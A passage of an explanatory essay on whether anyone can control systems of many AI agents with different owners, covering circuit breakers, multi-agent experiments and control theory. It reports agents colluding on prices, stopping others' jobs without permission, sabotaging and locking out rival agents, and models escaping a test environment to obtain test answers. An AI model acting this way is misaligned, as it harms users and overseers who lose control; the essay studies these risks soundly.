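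One organisation had used a rule written beforehand to stop a fall that it did not foresee and did not need to understand. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and even that was incomplete. It does not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London and whom US prosecutors accused in 2015 of contributing to the crash with orders that he never meant to carry out. Nobody can prove from a single case that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing is very hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can control emergent behaviour.

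The pause covered only the E-Mini. Many buyers had withdrawn from the other exchanges, where shares trade, and some share prices kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from their level moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

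The regulators responded with more **circuit breakers**, which are rules that automatically pause or slow an activity once it passes a set limit. The US already had one for the whole market, but the fall had not reached its 10% limit. From June 2010 the exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes, and later extended the rule to other shares. In 2013 they began to replace it with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average. They also lowered the first limit for the whole market to 7%, and trading stopped four times under this rule in March 2020.

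These rules also had unexpected effects. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many in funds that hold a basket of shares. With trading in some of the shares suspended, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell much further than those of the shares they held. A circuit breaker becomes part of the system it protects, so someone has to keep monitoring and adjusting it.

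### Where AI agents differ from traders

An exchange can pause trading because every order for its products passes through its computers. Agents that deal directly with one another over the internet have no such central point. Some do depend on a marketplace or a payment network, as in the medicine example, and the companies that run these could install their own circuit breakers. But each circuit breaker would cover only the traffic passing through that company's system, just as the pause in Chicago did not stop trading on the share exchanges.

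American exchanges also answer to American regulators, which could impose the same limits on all of them. When the agents and their hosts are in several countries, a pause in one country may only move the activity to another.

Markets are also easier to control because trading can stop for five seconds without much harm, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade afterwards. Pausing AI agents could be dangerous if they were in the middle of balancing an electricity grid, and no one can undo the release of private data once other people have copied it.

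Finally, a circuit breaker needs something to measure. A market has prices, and a sudden fall is an obvious sign of trouble. Harm from AI agents may be slow or hard to quantify. Even the price of the allergy medicine, which rose by half in a month, would not have triggered a rule based on a 10% change in five minutes. A limit on monthly increases would have caught it, but only if someone had foreseen the need to watch for slow rises.

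## What has been observed when many AI agents interact

Flocks, markets and the Game of Life are only analogies for a megasystem. Researchers have also run experiments on groups of AI agents, where they can compare the group with a single agent and test corrections. In most of these experiments, all the agents run on the same model and are controlled by the same researchers, so the results are limited evidence about agents with rival owners.

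### Strategies and conventions that nobody programmed

Schneider's example is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Neither team earned points for touching the objects.

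The agents began with no skills and learned by playing hide-and-seek. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. It took another 75 million before the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million more before the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort. They could do this because the simulation let agents move while holding the box beneath them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

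Box surfing surprised the people who had written every rule of the game, which is good evidence that competition can produce behaviour its designers do not foresee. But it does little to show that the designers could not control that behaviour, because they could have stopped the surfing by changing the rule that made it possible, and they already penalised agents for straying too far from the arena.

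Hide-and-seek agents changed through long training, whereas LLM agents can adapt within minutes to the text they read. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether such agents would settle on a shared convention. In the basic set-up, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

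Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but the populations favoured M because the agents responded to failure unevenly. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

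Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this, which is consistent with Schneider's remark about the bird and the flock. But the researchers traced the cause by giving a single agent different histories and recording its choices.

They also measured how many agents it takes to overturn a convention by adding agents that always used the rival letter. With one model, 2% of the population was enough to replace the weaker letter, but with another, it took 67% to replace the stronger one. Someone who owns only a few of the agents may therefore be able to steer all of them, though an attacker could use the same method. However, the letters meant nothing and every population consisted of copies of one model, so agents with money at stake, or a mixture of models, may be harder to sway.

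### Prices and crowding

When Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the high prices. Their agents wrote down plans after every round, and some of the plans included warnings against starting a price war. The researchers went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plans with such a warning and had it set its price again. On average, the price rose by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Inserting plans to undercut the competitor instead lowered it by about as much. Nobody knows what in the models' training led them to write these warnings, but a firm that can edit its agent's notes can still change the price.

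A firm's instructions to its own agent can also affect its competitor's prices. When one agent's instructions stressed only profit and the other's added that lower prices usually sell more, the second agent charged less and earned more. The first agent also charged less than it had against a copy of itself. One owner could thus profit by lowering both firms' prices, although those prices stayed above the competitive level.

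These markets had only two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiment, three to eight Claude agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

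*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of a real market with separate owners, German petrol stations. Profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that either station could have prevented the rise by not adopting the software, though neither had a commercial reason to do so.

Agents can also harm a group by all making the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each repeatedly asked the system to accept its own jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

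*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example in which nine agents each choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A can complete six jobs and service B two, so the group can finish eight at most. The agents do not know these capacities, but they all learn that an earlier job at A succeeded. If all nine choose A as a result, only six jobs get done and B goes unused. If each agent instead chooses A with a probability of 0.81, the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. Sharing good information is not enough in this example, because the agents have identical instructions but need to make different choices.

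Such crowding may be less common among agents with different owners. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Having different owners helps less if many of them rent the same model.

### Teams with one owner

A team of AI agents can be less safe than a single agent, even when its members share a goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams served the business goals better but followed the models' rules of conduct less closely.

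In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both targets. The researchers measured which target the programs missed.

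With most of the stronger models, a team of one manager and eight programmers caught far fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the strength of the model or from its record on another task.

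The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well, holding consistently for only one model.

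Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, who could change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both changes scored 32 points higher than the ordinary team.

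All the models came from Anthropic, and the remedy may work less well with other companies' models. It also depends on the agents having a single owner. Whoever runs the team can appoint a lead with power over every part, but nobody can give one company's agent the right to rewrite a rival's software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also treats agents "under singular governance" as a separate case.

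### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The experiment closest to Schneider's subject gives each agent a different person to serve. For *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In one version, a single agent, the coordinator, received everyone's requests. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In a third, the separate agents could not communicate directly. The researchers usually ran each version of a scenario 20 times and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

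The scenarios came from four settings:

- researchers whose jobs drew on one overnight computing budget
- programmers who each wanted a correction included in a software release before the deadline
- urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups of people who shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

A single agent could handle each request, so poor results pointed to a failure of coordination. The table gives the results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the software release, it shows the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved. For the clinic, it shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who lost that slot.

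| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent for everyone | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

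Communication helped in some settings and not in others. Without it, the agents that shared the computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, agents based on four of the five models did at least as well when they could not send messages, though they could still read the shared calendar and patient notes.

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so what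 benefited the group could conflict with each user's authority over their own work.

In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but tended not to move a routine appointment. In the group orders, they acted too soon. Almost every request eventually reached the agent that placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% of cases that agent had received it before ordering.

The remedies differed too. Adding a lead agent improved use of the computing budget at every team size, even when that agent could only give advice. When it was also instructed to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent firmer rules, chiefly not to send urgent patients elsewhere. Success with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So separate agents do not have to do worse than one agent that serves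 everybody.

A check in the ordering system helped with the group orders, but a leader did not. The check blocked an order until the agent placing it had read its messages. When the researchers repeated runs that had failed, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs with the check, compared with 46% without it.

When agents have different owners, the remedies differ in who could apply them. Giving every agent firmer rules requires the consent of every user, or of a developer that can write rules for all the agents. A leader helps only if other agents follow it, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may not have a leader. But the company that runs an ordering system could add the check by itself, without owning any of the agents. This is direct evidence that one party can improve the joint behaviour of agents that serve different people, at least when all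 the agents have to go through its system.

The experiment reproduces only part of what divides rival companies. The users wanted different things, but their requests left room for compromise. The researchers set up all the agents, and each team ran on a single model. Rivals might also refuse to use a coordinator, because it has to see everyone's requests. The scores measure how well the group served its users, not whether anyone could have stopped it.

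Anthropic tested a sharper conflict, in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents came to see one another as saboteurs and responded with sabotage. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their instructions to one another and asked for a human to step in. However, some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not always mean more restraint. All the agents in the test had far more power over the shared machine than a company would normally give another company's agent.

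### Agents in everyday use

The best figures from outside the laboratory are on the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, counted public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The number grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

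Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were of tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% to 65%. The other tools only read or analyse information. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Many agents now use tools that other agents helped to write. Stein found that 6% of new tool packages showed signs of help from an AI coding agent in January 2025, and 62% did by February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein could count only the packages in which the coding agent had left a trace. But "help" covers anything from a small correction to writing most of the program, and a person may have checked the result.

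The figures also leave out private tools, and a download does not show that an agent ever used the tool. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other computing work, so the growth is weaker evidence about agents in shops, banks or hospitals.

More importantly for Schneider's claim, Stein's figures show that agents increasingly depend on software tools from other organisations, but not how often they deal with strangers' agents. Such dealings are at least possible in ordinary products. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can add items to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash. They also cite a forecast that the coding agent Claude Code will write more than 20% of the public changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by the end of 2026.

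In August 2026 Anthropic still described true multi-agent systems as "in their infancy", though it expected agents to interact far more often soon. Stein says the dangers of many agents acting together are mostly theoretical so far. He also cites a survey in which 68% of the organisations that used agents limited what the agents could do, typically to ten steps before a person had to intervene. The connections a hybrid megasystem would need are growing quickly, but nobody has yet measured such a system in operation.

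### What "rogue" means

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

OpenAI owned all the agents, and Hugging Face owned the systems they entered. The incident is therefore evidence about emergence and about how far a company can contain its own agents, but not about divided ownership. OpenAI had full authority over the agents and still failed to contain them. Paliskara and colleagues draw a similar contrast between these agents, which shared a goal, and agents that serve different users, which may not.

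Sceptics think calling AI "rogue" flatters the companies that make it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The word "rogue" also suggests a machine with its own aims. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the models were trying to get the answers to a test they were taking. On a sceptical reading, they were still pursuing the task their developer had set, but by means it had not allowed. The Claude agents that sabotaged one another were likewise trying to carry out their instructions. On this reading, the fault lies with the people who set the tasks and limits, as it would with any badly designed machine.

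Platformer says, in reply to people who play down the incident, that it was the first publicly known case of a system of autonomous agents planning and carrying out such an attack. The sceptics' point about motives doesn't settle who was in control, because a company can lose control of a machine that has no motives.

The sceptical reading suggests that the remedy is for the owner to change the task or its limits. OpenAI could do that for every agent in its test, but in the medicine example each of the four owners could do it only for its own system.

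## What it takes to control a system of many parts

Whether any of the four owners in the medicine example could control the price alone depends on what counts as control. Premise 3 of Schneider's argument assumes that a party needs both authority over the parts and the capacity to foresee or correct what they do together. Research on control from engineering, management and mathematics suggests that this requirement is right for some kinds of control but too strict for others.

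### Setting goals and achieving them

Much of the writing on losing control of AI never defines control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and nobody controls a fair lottery by winning it once. The party in control may be a person, a company, a state or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. It has to meet four requirements:

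- It can set goals, and can change them when they fail or when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament cannot.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A bus company that plans its routes from the data in its app has a fault in the first step, because it may not notice elderly passengers who don't use the app.
- It has **requisite variety**, which means enough different responses to deal with whatever might push it off course.
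- The parts it relies on have goals that fit its own well enough.

Under this definition, whoever sets a goal decides what counts as attainable and reliable. This makes the definition flexible, but it also lets a party gain control by choosing an easy goal. A regulator whose only goal is to publish the price of the medicine every month would have full control in this sense, even if the price doubled. A claim that somebody or nobody controls a system therefore means little without a stated goal.

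The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold the more radical view that nobody can command a political system from outside, and that outsiders can only "perturb" it. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods these theorists recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are close to what Chin's group calls control. This seems right, because some perturbations reliably bring about what the person wanted and others don't, and people need a word for the difference.

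### Enough responses

The third requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who stated his law of requisite variety in 1956. A small case shows how it works. Suppose that a room without heating would settle at 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18°C, depending on the weather, and that its owner wants it at exactly 20°C. The heater then needs six settings, which add 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 degrees. If it has only two settings, which add 10 and 4 degrees, the best the owner can do is to use the first in the three coldest kinds of weather and the second in the others. The room ends up at 18, 20 or 22°C. Six kinds of weather and two settings leave three outcomes, and no cleverer choice of settings could leave fewer. In general, if a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome,

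number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

This partly supports Schneider. Thousands of agents with different owners can disturb one another in more ways than any one party has responses for, so no party could hold everything at exact values. But a looser goal needs fewer responses, because the controller can treat many disturbances alike. The owner of the two-setting heater, for example, can still keep the room between 18 and 22°C.

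A controller also has to use the responses available to it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, using the example of a heater that someone has set never to run at full power. A company is in a similar position if it could switch off a customer's agent but has a policy of never doing so.

The controller also needs some understanding of what it is controlling. According to a theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant proved in 1970, a good regulator must have a model of the system it regulates. The model has to include only what matters for the goal, so the theorem gives less support than it seems to for premise 3, under which control requires foresight. The owner of the room needs a thermometer and needs to know how much warmth each setting adds, but doesn't need a theory of the weather.

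### Control by whom, and at what level

Chin and colleagues show that control always belongs to some party and exists at some level, using the example of a delivery company. The company decides which parcels go where, and its drivers decide when to brake. The company cannot set a driver's moment-to-moment goals, and doesn't need to, as long as the parcels arrive. It influences the drivers indirectly, for example with a bonus for punctual deliveries. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep at every moment.

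The two parties' goals have to be aligned only where their activities meet. A driver may dislike the company's plans for growth, or want to learn the guitar, without affecting the deliveries. This matters for a hybrid megasystem, whose owners are often competitors. Their rivalry makes the fourth requirement harder to meet, but a rule or payment that makes the desired behaviour in their interest may be enough.

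Stricter rules usually leave the parts of a system with fewer ways to respond when something unexpected happens. If a company dictated every turn its drivers took, for example, they might be stuck when a road closed. Chin and colleagues think no party can have absolute control, partly because anyone who relies on others has to leave some decisions to them.

In the medicine example, the supplier told its agent to maximise profit, and the retailer told its agent never to run out of stock. Profit presumably rose and the retailer has plenty of stock, so by the standard of those instructions neither owner has lost control. The retailer probably has lost control at a higher level, because it wanted the stock to make money and now pays 50% more for it. Patients who hoped to keep paying the old price have also lost some control, although no AI system has gained any. Chin and colleagues stress that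 such losses of control can happen with AI far below superintelligence. One of their examples is a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can handle.

### Foreseeing, steering, limiting and stopping

Since a party can control one thing about a system and not another, it helps to separate four abilities that discussions of megasystems often run together:

- **foreseeing**, or predicting what the system will do
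- **steering**, or bringing the system to a chosen state
- **limiting**, or keeping some quantity within bounds
- **stopping**, or bringing an activity to an end, in the whole system or a part of it.

Foreseeing what a system will do is not a form of control, though it can help with the other three. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot change them. Limiting a system may take very little foresight, as the five-second trading pause in Chicago during the flash crash showed.

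Stopping a system is often the easiest of the four and steering it the hardest, but there are exceptions. For example, a pilot can steer an airliner but cannot stop it in mid-air.

### Driver nodes

In network theory, a network is controllable if outside signals can move all its nodes from any starting values to any chosen values in a finite time (Liu and Barabási, 2016, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*). A node might be an AI agent, and its value might be the price the agent charges or the number of boxes it orders.

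The basic model is linear. Each node changes at a rate that depends, in fixed proportions, on the values of the nodes that influence it and on any signal it receives from outside:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x is the list of all N values and u is the list of outside signals. The table A records how strongly each node influences every other, and B records where the signals enter.

In 1963 Rudolf Kalman published a test for such systems. The network is controllable if and only if the matrix

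[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

has rank N. The first block, B, describes where the signals act directly, AB describes where they act after one step through the network, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the signals can move the network. If it equals N, they can move it in every direction.

In a simple example, a hub influences two other nodes, the second twice as strongly as the first, and a single signal enters at the hub. The three columns of the matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so the rank is 2, one short of the 3 needed for full control. The controller can move the hub and the other two nodes, but the second node always moves twice as far as the first, so no signal to the hub can raise one and lower the other. A second signal entering at the first node would add the column (0, 1, 0) and raise the rank to 3.

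Kalman's test requires the exact strength of every link, which people seldom know, and it becomes unreliable in large networks. In the 1970s C.-T. Lin showed that a map of the links is usually enough, because a network that is controllable for one set of strengths is controllable for almost all others. In 2011 Liu, Barabási and Jean-Jacques Slotine used Lin's result to count the **driver nodes**, the points that must each receive their own outside signal for anyone to steer the whole network.

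The count depends on a "matching", a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the largest possible matching contains M links, then

number of driver nodes = the larger of N − M and 1.

A link in the matching passes a signal to the node it points to, so any node without such a link needs its own signal.

Suppose five agents form a one-way chain, in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and so on. All four links can belong to the matching, so the number of driver nodes is 5 − 4 = 1, and the controller only has to signal the first agent. Now suppose one agent, the hub, influences four others, which influence nobody. All four links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them, and the number of driver nodes is 5 − 1 = 4. The controller has to signal the hub and any three of the others.

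Yet cutting off the hub ends its influence on all four agents at once. In the linear model, each of them then stays at the value it had reached. This network can therefore be stopped through one agent, even though steering it requires access to four. The chain can be steered through its first agent, but cutting that agent off does not stop the others, because the second still has some value and keeps influencing the third.

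If each of the five agents has a different owner, what any one owner can do depends on the shape of the network. In the chain, the owner of the first agent could in theory steer the whole system. In the network with a hub, no single owner could steer the whole system, but the hub's owner could stop it. So premise 1, that the parts have different owners, isn't enough to determine whether one party can steer or stop a megasystem. The mathematics also doesn't establish whether the AI industry has hubs of this kind or who owns them.

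Larger networks can need many driver nodes. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, applied the method to World Dynamics, a 1971 simulation of the world's population, capital, pollution and natural resources. They found that steering all 64 of its variables to arbitrary values would require controlling 34 of them, or 53%. They also measured how much of the model one could steer through each variable alone. The best variables, such as land area, gave control over 44% of the model's independent directions, while "quality of life" gave control over 2%.

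No government directly controls half the world's variables, and none needs to set all the others to exact values. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Target control of complex networks* that controlling the whole of a large network is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and they study how to control only a chosen set of nodes. This takes fewer driver nodes than the theory of full control suggests. In a network that branches like a tree, one node can control several targets if each lies at a different distance from it. The four agents around the hub are all one step away, so the hub's owner could steer any one of them to a chosen value but could not set two of them independently.

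### One driver in theory, many in practice

The number of driver nodes depends on details that the map leaves out. Many real nodes change without any outside influence, as when a rumour fades or a stock of medicine runs down. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) criticised how the theory had been applied to networks. If every node changes in this way, and the rates are free to differ, a single signal is enough to control a network of any size.

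Around the hub, for example, the four agents would respond to the same signal at different speeds, and a carefully timed signal could use those differences to control them separately. Liu and Barabási answer that the rates may not be independent of one another. If all the nodes have identical dynamics, they need as many driver nodes as they would if they had no dynamics of their own. The same five agents may therefore need four drivers or one, depending on how alike they are.

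A single signal can also require access to many parts of a system. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from the full set of nodes that a signal has to enter directly. Five unconnected agents whose states fade at different rates need only one signal, but the controller has to connect it to all five. A party with access to one agent therefore can't necessarily steer the rest, even if the system has few drivers.

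Controlling a system also takes effort. Engineers measure it by adding up the square of the control signal over time, and they call the total "energy" even when nothing physical is involved. In the networks that Liu and Barabási review, the most energy a controller might need grows roughly as e to the power N/D, where N is the number of nodes and D is the number of driver nodes. For 100 nodes, that is a factor of about 10⁴³ with one driver node and about 22,000 with ten.

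Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, traced the problem to long chains. The energy needed to control a chain rises exponentially with its length. Once a chain had more than seven nodes, ordinary computer arithmetic was no longer precise enough to bring it reliably close to its target. Of the 18 real networks the researchers tested, 15 were uncontrollable in practice with the minimum number of drivers. With more drivers, 17 of the 18 were controllable. In a simple chain, one extra signal near the middle cut the energy needed by a factor of almost ten million.

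These results are evidence against the idea that one party could steer a large megasystem from a single well-chosen point, even if doing so is possible in theory. They also suggest that control becomes much easier with access to more points. If those points belong to different owners, the owners have a reason to cooperate.

All of this applies to linear systems, but most real systems are nonlinear. Doubling a price, for example, may have much more or much less than double the effect on sales. The linear theory is still a fair guide near a state of balance, but a system that passes its test there may not be controllable far from that state. A system can also be controllable even though its linear approximation fails the test. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car, whose approximation fails because neither steering nor driving moves the car directly sideways. Drivers can still park in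 narrow spaces by going back and forth.

Applying the theory also requires an accurate map of the network. Schneider's network identification problem is that nobody may have such a map, and AI agents can change the network's connections while they work. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in networked control systems, warns of decisions that make sense locally but conflict across the network, and of disturbances that spread before anyone detects them. It proposes connection rules that guarantee stability, and would let a model change something only if the guarantee still holds. This approach limits what the models can do to the network instead of trying to steer them, and it works only where somebody can enforce the rules.

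More connections can sometimes make a system easier to control. Networks often have layers, such as one for messages and another for payments. *Optimized Control of Duplex Networks*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier research in which links between layers made a system controllable even though one of its layers was not controllable alone. As a megasystem becomes more entangled, it may become harder to understand but, in some places, easier to influence.

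### Pinning control

Engineers often settle for less than full control. In **pinning control**, the controller acts on a few nodes and relies on the links to bring the others along. The aim is to get all the nodes to follow one common course, which is much less than giving each its own chosen value. Sorrentino, di Bernardo and colleagues, in *Pinning-Controllability of Complex Networks*, compare the pinned nodes to the pacemaker cells that set the rhythm of a heart. Each pinned node receives the signal

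u = κ(s − x),

where s is the value on the desired course, x is the node's present value and κ is the strength of the correction. The further the node strays, the harder the signal pulls it back.

The hub and its four agents show how much easier this is. If each of the four keeps moving towards the hub's value, the controller can bring all five agents to 15 just by pinning the hub at 15 and waiting. Even then, giving the five agents different values of the controller's choosing would still take four drivers.

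Sorrentino and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 chaotic oscillators, whose exact course is practically impossible to predict far ahead, and pinned a tenth of them. The others could fail to follow if the corrective signal was too weak or too strong. Pinning more oscillators reduced the remaining error.

The method needs favourable conditions. The oscillators were identical, the links pulled them towards one another, and the common course had to be one that a single oscillator could follow by itself. Some AI agents imitate one another, as Ashery and colleagues' letter-choosing agents and Anthropic's selling agents did. But agents that try to undercut or outwit their rivals may move away from a pinned agent.

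Pinning is a problem for premise 3 because it can work without authority over the other parts. A public pharmacy could, for example, join the marketplace and always sell the allergy medicine at $10.50. If the other sellers' software matched its price, the price would fall across the marketplace, although the pharmacy had no power over anyone else's agent. But the pharmacy might fail for the same reason as the second supplier, if the payment service declined its first sales.

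### Premise 3 and the price of the medicine

The driver-node count gives an odd result for the medicine example. We can describe each of the four systems by one number: how many of the second supplier's payments the payment service approves, how high the matching agent ranks the first supplier, how much the buying agent orders from the first supplier, and what the selling agent charges. Approvals affect the ranking, the ranking affects the orders, and the orders and the price affect each other. The links from approvals to ranking, from ranking to orders, and from orders to price form a matching of three, so the number of driver nodes is 4 − 3 = 1. The driver is the payment service, which is the only system that the others don't influence in this sketch.

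In theory, the card network could steer the price of an allergy medicine by approving and declining payments to a different supplier. But this isn't control in the ordinary sense, because the network would have to know exactly how the other three systems react, influence the price through a chain of three links, and decline legitimate payments in a carefully timed pattern.

More ordinary goals give a more useful picture:

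| Goal | Who could achieve it alone |
|---|---|
| Foresee the rise to $15 | None of the four owners |
| Set the price, the orders, the ranking and the approvals to chosen values | None of the four owners, in practice |
| Set the supplier's own price at $12 | The supplier |
| Keep prices on the marketplace below $11 | The marketplace |
| End sales of the medicine on the marketplace | The marketplace, or the card network if every buyer pays through it |

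Premise 3 is plausible for the second goal, which concerns the whole system, but too strict for the last three. One owner could achieve each of those without authority over all the parts and without foreseeing what the parts would do together. A better version would be that a party needs enough access, authority and capacity for its particular goal. Premise 4, that no single party has what it needs, then requires a separate defence for each goal. It is easy to defend for the goal of steering everything, but few people want to do that. A critic who worries about the price of medicines, or about an attack by a group of agents, mostly wants to limit or stop something.

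Much of Schneider's argument still holds under the amended premise. The only owner that could set the price at $12 directly is the supplier, which profits from the rise. A limit also has to hold when those it restrains try to get around it. The marketplace could run a simple loop that reads the prices, compares them with a limit of $11 and hides any offer above it. But the selling agent, still instructed to maximise profit, might put fewer tablets in each box, add a delivery charge or move its best stock to another site. To counter the first two moves, the marketplace would have to watch pack sizes and delivery charges as well, which is an instance of Ashby's law. It could not counter the third, because it has no control over what the supplier does elsewhere.

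## Ownership and authority when a system has many owners

The marketplace in the medicine example has no authority beyond its own platform, so it cannot follow the selling agent to another site. Schneider relies on limits like this one when inferring a lack of authority from divided ownership. But people can have authority over things without owning them, or own things without having much say over them.

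### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, which different people can hold. The best-known list comes from "Ownership" (1961), an essay by the Oxford legal scholar Tony Honoré, who identifies eleven elements of full ownership. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it, and how), take the income from it, and sell or destroy it. They also include burdens, since owners must not use their property in ways that harm others, and creditors may be able to seize it to settle a debt.

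In a rented flat, the rights that make up ownership are split between different people. The tenant possesses and uses the flat, and a letting agent may manage it. The landlord takes the rent and can sell the building, but usually cannot walk in uninvited.

Ownership rights are also split within a single AI agent. The US developer can change the buying agent's model or cut off access to it. The retailer pays to use the agent, writes its instructions and keeps the profit on the medicine it resells. The Chinese developer of the selling agent's model may still set licence terms, but the supplier has its own copy, runs it as it likes and keeps the income. So premise 1 of Schneider's argument, that the parts belong to different organisations, if anything understates how divided a hybrid megasystem is. The right to manage matters most for control, and the holder of the legal title may not have it.

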